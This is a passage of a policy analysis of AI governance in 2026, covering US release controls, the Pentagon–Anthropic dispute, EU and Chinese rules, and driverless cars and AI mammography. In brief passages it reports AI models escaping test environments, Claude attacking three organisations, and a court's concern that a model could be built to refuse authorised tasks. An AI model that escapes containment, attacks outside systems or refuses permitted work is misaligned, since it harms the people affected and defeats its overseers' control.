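The White House denies that it controls AI releases. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had a "green light", an official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide what to release. The administration gave a similar answer in July to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a story about officials choosing who gets early access. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose a mandatory permit,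 because that would require a statute and the order doesn't invoke one.

That last point is legally correct but may matter little in practice. Anthropic complied within hours and had its models back in 19 days, sooner than most lawsuits are resolved. A company that loses sales every day and needs officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason to negotiate, even if it would eventually win in court.

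Still, "licensing" overstates what happened in one respect. A licensing system normally has published conditions and entitles any applicant who meets them to a licence. These companies have neither. They also don't seem to face long waits, since Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn. The government has shown that it can hold back a model it is worried about, but not that every model must wait for approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the arrangement a "shadow AI policy", which seems more accurate.

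Few of the critics oppose any such government power. Conner thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, in its statement of 12 June, also supports a power to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. Both could accept a slower release but object to leaving that decision to an official's discretion.

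### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a short agreement on safety. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. The name comes from Trump's new term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a frontier company should have:

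- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. For now the Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

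The Accord reaches further than the export controls did in one way, because it covers training as well as deployment. It therefore applies to accidents like those of the summer, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of test environments before any customer was involved. But nothing enforces the Accord except the companies' own interest in keeping their word. It sets no standard that a model could fail, and no auditor can stop a training run.

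Supporters interpreted the safety pact in opposite ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. The pact includes no commitment to slow down, so both supporters and opponents of pacing could sign it. On the day of the signing, Trump asked for both more auditing and faster construction. He repeated his support for building data centres quickly and said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

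### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic both wanted the military to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude was already part of the Pentagon's systems, and Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work. The two sides disagreed about using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which Anthropic still prohibited.

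Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (officially Secretary of War) told his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a supplier's products. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

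The government acted under two different statutes, which is why there are two rulings.

| Court | Date | Result | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, Judge Rita Lin | 27 August 2026 | For Anthropic | The designation punished a critic and violated the company's constitutional rights |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 25 September 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1 | The department had ample support for finding a national security risk |

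MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court before the second ruling that the two designations were separate actions. So both rulings can stand, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out under the second.

The judges disagreed more about the facts than about the law. Lin didn't believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage, because it had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority in Washington, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic was considering a further appeal (Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). In October it asked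 the full court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon evidently cared more about who sets the terms for using Claude than about how soon it could use it, so a scale from fast to slow can't describe its dispute with Anthropic. If the department had 100 possible uses for Claude and Anthropic allowed 98, a buyer who cared only about fast adoption would take the 98 and argue about the other two later. The department instead gave up all 100 from Anthropic. It could turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work at about the same time, so military adoption of AI as a whole may not have slowed much.

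Anthropic was willing to release Claude to the military immediately, on terms that excluded two uses, so its position was not a slow one either. The Pentagon's objection to any limits set by the developer also seems inconsistent with what the government did in June, when it imposed limits on foreign users that the developer opposed.

### What the November 2026 elections may change

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most of the states' governors. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, could affect policy on AI capability, deployment and regulation in different ways.

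It could most easily affect release, or at least the secrecy around it. Either chamber can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, so a majority in one could press for the unpublished framework. Conner urged the next Congress to do this if the current one wouldn't. Rewriting the rules is harder because a statute needs both chambers and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto. Members have already introduced bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

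Congress could also slow the government's own adoption of AI without restricting private adoption. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* makes a case for having the Senate approve major government uses of AI, as it does senior officials, because one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

The pace of capability development may depend more on local politics. The Straits Times reported that, before the vote, communities across the country were opposing data centres because of electricity demand and higher bills, and that Republicans saw a political risk. A county that refuses a data centre to protect its electricity supply also slightly reduces the computing power available for frontier research, whatever its voters think of AI. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. Many more of them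 could vote on a data centre than will ever vote on a training run.

State laws may change too. Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, could not run again for governor of California, so his successor will decide how firmly to enforce that law and whether to sign stricter bills.

### Federal actions by axis

| Axis | Federal action | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability pace | Faster permits for data centres and power; no limits on training | Faster |
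| Release | Support for open-weight models, 2025 | Faster |
| Release | Government access before release, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the limited launch of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Slower for the strongest models |
| Adoption | More AI in government; help for hospitals, banks and utilities | Faster |
| Adoption | Removal of Claude from Pentagon systems | Slower for one supplier |
| Safety requirements | Attempts to override state laws | Looser |
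| Safety requirements | The Accord's controls and audits | Stricter, but voluntary |
| Sector rules | Sandboxes and a search for rules to remove | Looser |

"Accelerationist" accurately describes most of the government's AI policy in 2025 and 2026, including its policy on data centres, adoption and sector rules, but is badly misleading about its policy on model release. In June 2026 an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation took a commercial model away from everyone who used it, which no earlier American government had done.

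Restrictions on release had very little effect on the other axes, at least in the first few months. If policy were a single choice between fast and slow, fear of Mythos should have slowed other things as well. Instead, the order that delayed frontier models also sent them to rural hospitals, and the president who signed the Accord spent the same day promoting data centres. A defender of the fast-or-slow view could fairly reply that the interruptions were small, lasting 19 days and 13 days, after which everything went on as fast as before.

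The label also leaves out the issues the administration fought hardest over. It wanted federal officials rather than states to write the rules, and the Pentagon rather than Anthropic to decide how the military uses Claude. The summer's restrictions gave officials a say in who could use the newest models. A preference for federal control explains these choices better than a preference for speed does. But it doesn't explain the Accord, which left the companies to police themselves, so "federal control" would also be a poor single label.

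## The European Union and China

The European Union passed the first comprehensive law on AI, but it doesn't limit how quickly a company may improve its models. The Chinese government has set deadlines for its economy to adopt AI, and its regulators also check what a chatbot will say before the public can use it. Commentators usually call the EU's AI policy slow and China's fast, which leaves out part of each.

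### Two parts of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes almost no requirements on most AI systems. It places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models and high-risk uses.

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build products on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of such a model must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These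 providers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

High-risk uses are those that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or assisting in surgery. The company that sells such a system must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers and other organisations that use the system have lighter duties. The high-risk category doesn't depend on whether the system contains a frontier model. A CV-sorting program built on a simple, decade-old model can be high-risk, and running a poetry chatbot on the newest model doesn't make it high-risk.

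| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The model's developer | The seller of the AI system and the organisation using it |
| Main enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
| Start of the duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Start of the Commission's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | – |
| Closest axis | Safety requirements | Sector rules |

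The match with the axes is loose because the duties for high-risk AI systems belong to a law that applies across sectors. But those duties apply field by field, and legislators can change them without changing the rules for models, as they did in 2026.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started once the necessary standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the two dates in the table. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made those dates the fixed start dates.

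| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun. Legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in August 2026 that only eight member states had told the Commission about their official contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

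"Deregulation" describes the omnibus's new dates well enough but fits the rest of the law poorly. The omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It gave the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own model. It also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must now amend to include equivalent safety requirements.

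The postponement may also affect adoption, because a high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without complying, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must comply from its first sale. This gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline and not to improve them much afterward. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

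### Powers over model developers

The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on schedule on 2 August 2026, within a week of the EU postponing its rules for hiring software.

The European Commission can now demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Breaches of the high-risk duties will carry the same maximum once those duties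 apply.

Losing the European market could cost such a company far more than the fine. The power to have a model withdrawn therefore gives the EU some control over release, but it works differently from the American interventions of 2026. A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch. Before the Commission can fine it, the developer receives the preliminary findings and can respond to them, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. Adam Conner and other critics of the American system wanted published rules and court review of this kind.

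It is less certain whether the Commission can use these powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 staff. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

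The first test of the new powers concerns that hack and a similar incident in which Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

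The investigations may fail because both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the law covers only models on the EU market and excludes those a developer is still using for research or prototyping before launch. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this kind of case.

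The Commission can also argue from Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The research exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase to mean planned trials, and an agent breaking out of a test doesn't really fit that description.

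The Commission's argument seems reasonable for a model that its developer later sells in Europe, but weak for one that is only used internally. The second case matters more for the pace of capability, because a company that kept its strongest model private and used it only to build successors could stay outside the Act altogether. If the lawyers who favour a narrow reading are right, European law regulates models for sale strictly but barely covers the use of private models to develop better ones.

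### European programmes for adoption

The EU also spends money to spread AI faster. Its overview of the AI Act presents the law as part of a set of policies that includes the AI Innovation Package, the AI Continent Action Plan and the AI Factories. The AI Factories give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers. Under a 2025 plan, the EU also wants to help build up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In October 2025 the Commission added the Apply AI Strategy, which directs about €1 billion towards the use of AI in fields such as health care, energy and manufacturing.

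In 2022 the EU also set a target for 75% of European companies to use cloud computing, AI or large-scale data analysis by 2030. A firm that only stores its files in the cloud would seem to count, so the target is easier to meet than it sounds. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

The omnibus itself promotes adoption by letting the AI Office run an EU-wide regulatory sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies. An official could postpone the hiring rules, fund the sandbox and prepare to investigate OpenAI in the same year without contradicting herself, because each measure concerns a different axis.

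### What European experts expected

Critics often complain that European AI law drives innovation away. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) put this complaint to a panel of experts in a Policy Delphi. A Delphi study questions experts over several rounds without telling them who else is answering. The usual aim is consensus, but a Policy Delphi is designed to find out where the experts disagree and why.

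In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 people who worked on digital policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve took part in both, so the panel had 29 members. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and non-profits. In the first round they rated the probability and desirability of statements about the future, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second they rated particular policies. The table gives the first-round results that relate to speed.

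| Statement | Likely | Unlikely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | About 10% | 46% | 48% |
| The EU's approach will hinder innovation and lead companies, investors and workers to go elsewhere | 19% | 46% | 5% |

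The panel worried far more about governments falling behind than about European rules doing economic damage, but this is weak evidence about innovation. The 19% who expected harm were four people. Only two of the 22 first-round respondents came from industry, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the panel's make-up may explain why regulation ranked last among its concerns. The survey also took place before any of the Act's duties applied, so the answers are forecasts.

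The questions also combine separate choices, a weakness they share with polls on whether AI is developing too fast. The second statement covered restrictions on the "development and deployment" of larger models together. The third covered the EU's approach to regulation as a whole, so respondents could not say that the high-risk duties would hurt small firms but the rules for models would not.

In the second round, the panel scored how much priority the EU should give to different stages of an AI system's life. Out of a possible 95, computing power scored 77, training 76, design and data 75, deployment 73 and social adoption 72. These experts thought the EU should attend to all of these stages.

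They also made one good prediction. When asked what would keep the EU's rules from going out of date, they ranked adequate enforcement resources first, above any feature of the legal text. Two years later, legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

### China's AI Plus initiative

China's main adoption policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It calls for using AI throughout six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The name recalls Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries.

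The State Council's document says that "intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications should reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, AI should have brought the country into a new stage of economic and social development. Ministries and provinces write their own plans to meet these goals, and some cities give companies vouchers towards their computing bills, but the State Council doesn't order any particular firm to buy anything.

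The targets are ambitious, but the document doesn't explain how to calculate the rate. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as an intelligent terminal, ordinary phone sales could account for much of the progress towards the targets. The definition matters a great deal, since the American figures show a much larger share of people than of firms using AI. China could nominally meet its 2030 target while most of its factories were still organised as before.

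China's AI Plus initiative is mainly about adoption, though it also aims for better models and more computing power. The EU and China have both set adoption targets for 2030, and both measure adoption loosely. China's target is higher and its government pushes harder, but both are promoting wider deployment.

### Rules on content and labels

China regulates what AI produces more tightly than the United States does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the state. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

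A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024, shows what the assessment involves:

1. The developer writes a set of at least 2,000 test questions that covers the forbidden kinds of content.
2. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It asks questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
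4. It asks harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The last step keeps a developer from passing by having its model refuse everything. It also suggests that the regulator wants the services to be useful. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed their filings.

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A hospital or factory that uses a model internally doesn't need to file. The government has thus set two axes differently, controlling release to the public while leaving industry free to adopt AI. The filing requirement is also a safety requirement, but it mostly protects the state from speech it dislikes. By 2025, China had published voluntary guidance for companies on dangers such as loss of human control, whereas EU law makes assessing that risk mandatory.

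The two governments nearly agree on labelling. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese services have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms have to look for the hidden labels and warn users. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes the EU's version, which also requires visible labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video and audio. It took effect on 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on sale. Although China is supposedly fast on AI and the EU slow, China's rule was in force eleven months earlier.

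China has sector rules too. Its 2022 rules for online medicine forbid using AI to write prescriptions automatically, even though AI Plus now encourages hospitals to use AI to help with diagnosis.

### Shortage of advanced chips

China's policy on capability pace is harder to infer, because its companies can't get as many advanced chips as they want. The United States restricts exports of the best chips, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough substitutes. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and finds that the Chinese site has only about 7% as much computing capacity. This is a good indication of what a single very large training run could use, though it doesn't compare the two countries' total capacity.

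Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips, and had never been money. China's own government has also contributed to the chip shortage. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government evidently accepted a worse shortage for a while to support domestic chip-makers. A scale from slow to fast can't represent this choice of independence over speed.

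### Draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or published papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

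Although the list is still a proposal, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls differ from the American directive of June 2026, which restricted who could use Anthropic's models, wherever the models were running. China's draft would restrict where a model may run but let foreign customers use it remotely. Both policies govern release, and both governments want their own industries to move quickly. The Chinese version is much less likely to interrupt service, since a company can keep a model on servers in China and still sell access to it. It would also keep the model itself, which a foreign rival might copy, within reach of Chinese law.

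### Chinese reactions to the calls for pacing

When American executives called for slower frontier AI development in September 2026, the Chinese government described the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", Collins (2026) reports in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

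President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China catch up. His objection and Beijing's can't both be right about the same plan. If the United States slowed down alone, China would gain, and Beijing would have good reason to welcome it. But Amodei's essay described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and combined pacing with tighter controls on chips. Beijing was responding to that combination, and understandably read it as an attempt to hold China back.

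A country that is behind also has a reason to distrust an equal slowdown. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and both countries halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs twelve months to reach the United States' current level. A common ceiling on capability would let China catch up, as it would a trailing company. So a Chinese official who rejected proportional cuts might still accept a ceiling. Guo's statement doesn't show which kind of limit, if any, his government would consider.

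Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported limits in principle. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in a statement on "red lines" for AI. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The statement came more than two years before the pacing essays, and the Chinese signers didn't speak for their government.

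### Chosen and forced settings

| Axis | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capability pace | No limit on training; public money for computing power | No limit on training; state support, but too few advanced chips |
| Release | No permission needed; the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal | Tests and filing before a public launch at home; draft licences for some exports |
| Adoption | Target for 2030, with subsidies and sandboxes | Targets for 2027 and 2030, with pressure on ministries and provinces |
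| Safety requirements | Binding risk assessment for the most advanced models | Binding tests of content; voluntary guidance on loss of control |
| Sector rules | High-risk duties in 2027 and 2028 | Rules for particular fields, such as online medicine |

Neither the EU nor China is uniformly slow or fast on capability, deployment and regulation, but this mix alone doesn't show that a government can set its pace on each separately. A pace counts as a policy choice only if the government could have chosen a different one. One way to check is to ask what the government would do if whatever obstacle it faces disappeared.

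China would surely train larger models if it had more chips. Its slower capability progress is therefore mostly due to the chip shortage, and it would be a mistake to cite China as a country that decided to put adoption ahead of frontier capability. The shortage may have encouraged the emphasis on adoption, because a company that can't build the largest model can still sell useful products. It may also help explain why Chinese developers release so many open-weight models, since a developer without enough chips to serve foreign customers loses less by letting them run the model on their own chips. But Internet Plus began years before the chip controls, which suggests that Beijing would be promoting adoption anyway. China's content tests are plainly a choice, since no shortage required them.

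The EU's position on capability also largely reflects its circumstances. None of the leading frontier companies is European, so if Brussels limited training at home, it would give up little and barely slow progress at the frontier. Its decision to leave training unlimited is therefore hardly any evidence of how fast it wants AI to improve.

The omnibus is better, though imperfect, evidence of a choice. Legislators reopened the whole Act, postponed the high-risk duties and kept the rules for models on schedule. They did this partly because the standards for the high-risk duties were missing, while model developers already had a code of practice to follow. But legislators could have started the high-risk duties without standards and let companies struggle, or postponed the rules for models as well. They also added a new ban in the same law, which nothing forced them to do.

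## Driverless cars, cancer screening and classrooms

A government that can set rules for sectors separately from rules for models, as the EU did in 2026, must still decide how quickly each sector should adopt AI. Taxi services, breast clinics and schools all faced that decision that year, with the same frontier models on sale. The evidence favoured a different speed for each. It even favoured different speeds within one sector, since California let driverless taxis keep operating in its cities but banned them from its freeways.

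### Who permits driverless cars in California

Two state agencies share the decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads without a person at the wheel. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a new taxi company has to go through four stages:

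1. It tests its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver on board.
2. It tests them for another 50,000 miles without one.
3. It applies to the DMV for a deployment permit, with a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.
4. It applies to the commission for permission to charge fares, with a plan for protecting passengers.

Heavy lorries, which the DMV first allowed in April 2026, must complete 500,000 miles at each testing stage. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that the new DMV rules did not change the commission's requirements. A company can therefore receive the two permits at different times. Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego after the DMV enlarged the area where it could drive, according to CBS News'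 *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

Until April 2026 the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, run a paid service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to shut down the whole service, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

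The April rules gave the DMV intermediate options it lacked in 2023. It can now limit the size of a company's fleet, restrict the areas, types of road, hours or weather in which its cars drive, or require a person in the car.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower. Its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower.

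Waymo's crash count comes from reports that federal rules require. The human figure comes from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The company cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

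Waymo sells rides and needs regulators' permission to expand, so it has an interest in this result. It also chose the measures. But other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. Mileage is the hardest figure for outsiders to check, and companies don't have to report it to the federal government. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to account for the whole difference.

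An outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. For all crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. So the evidence supports faster adoption of Waymo's cars on city streets, but not of driverless cars in general.

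### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety, mainly because of the danger to construction workers. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

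The ban took effect on 11 November. The DMV had already imposed restrictions when Waymo cars also entered construction zones on 18 May, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the DMV imposed the ban by modifying Waymo's permit. The ban lasts until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Its cars still carry passengers on California's other streets.

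Waymo's safety figures can't settle whether the DMV was right, because they leave out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a comparison. Collecting enough crash data would take a long time. Suppose human drivers cause one serious-injury crash in every 10 million freeway miles (an invented rate). If driverless cars were equally dangerous, the chance of seeing no such crash in *n* million miles would be e^(−*n*/10), which falls to 5% only at about 30 million miles. A regulator who wants to act before someone gets hurt therefore has to rely on near misses. Four near misses within two days, after a failed attempt to prevent them, are a good reason to act.

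They were not a good reason to stop the city service. The California State Assembly counted more than a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025. If Waymo's figures are right, replacing its cars with human drivers would lead to about three more injury crashes per million city miles. A single pace of deployment would have been too slow for the city or too fast for the freeway. But under the rules that applied until April, the DMV would have had to suspend the whole service, do nothing, or ask the company to cut back voluntarily, as it did with Cruise.

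The DMV's narrow rule still affected service in states where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, and that it paused them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in California. Extending the pause to other states was sensible, since the same software could make the same mistake in Arizona.

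### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence on AI is better for breast screening than for driverless cars, because researchers could randomly assign women to AI or ordinary screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial there tested a method in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or medium scores and two read those with high scores, while the software marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading.

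Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results in January 2026.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

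Because specificity was equal, AI did not increase false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that earlier results had shown 44% less reading work for radiologists.

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Cancers that appear between screenings tend to be aggressive, so a lower rate would be welcome. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. Gommers and colleagues set out to show only that AI wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded.

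Sensitivity can improve in two ways, because it is

found at screening ÷ (found at screening + found between screenings).

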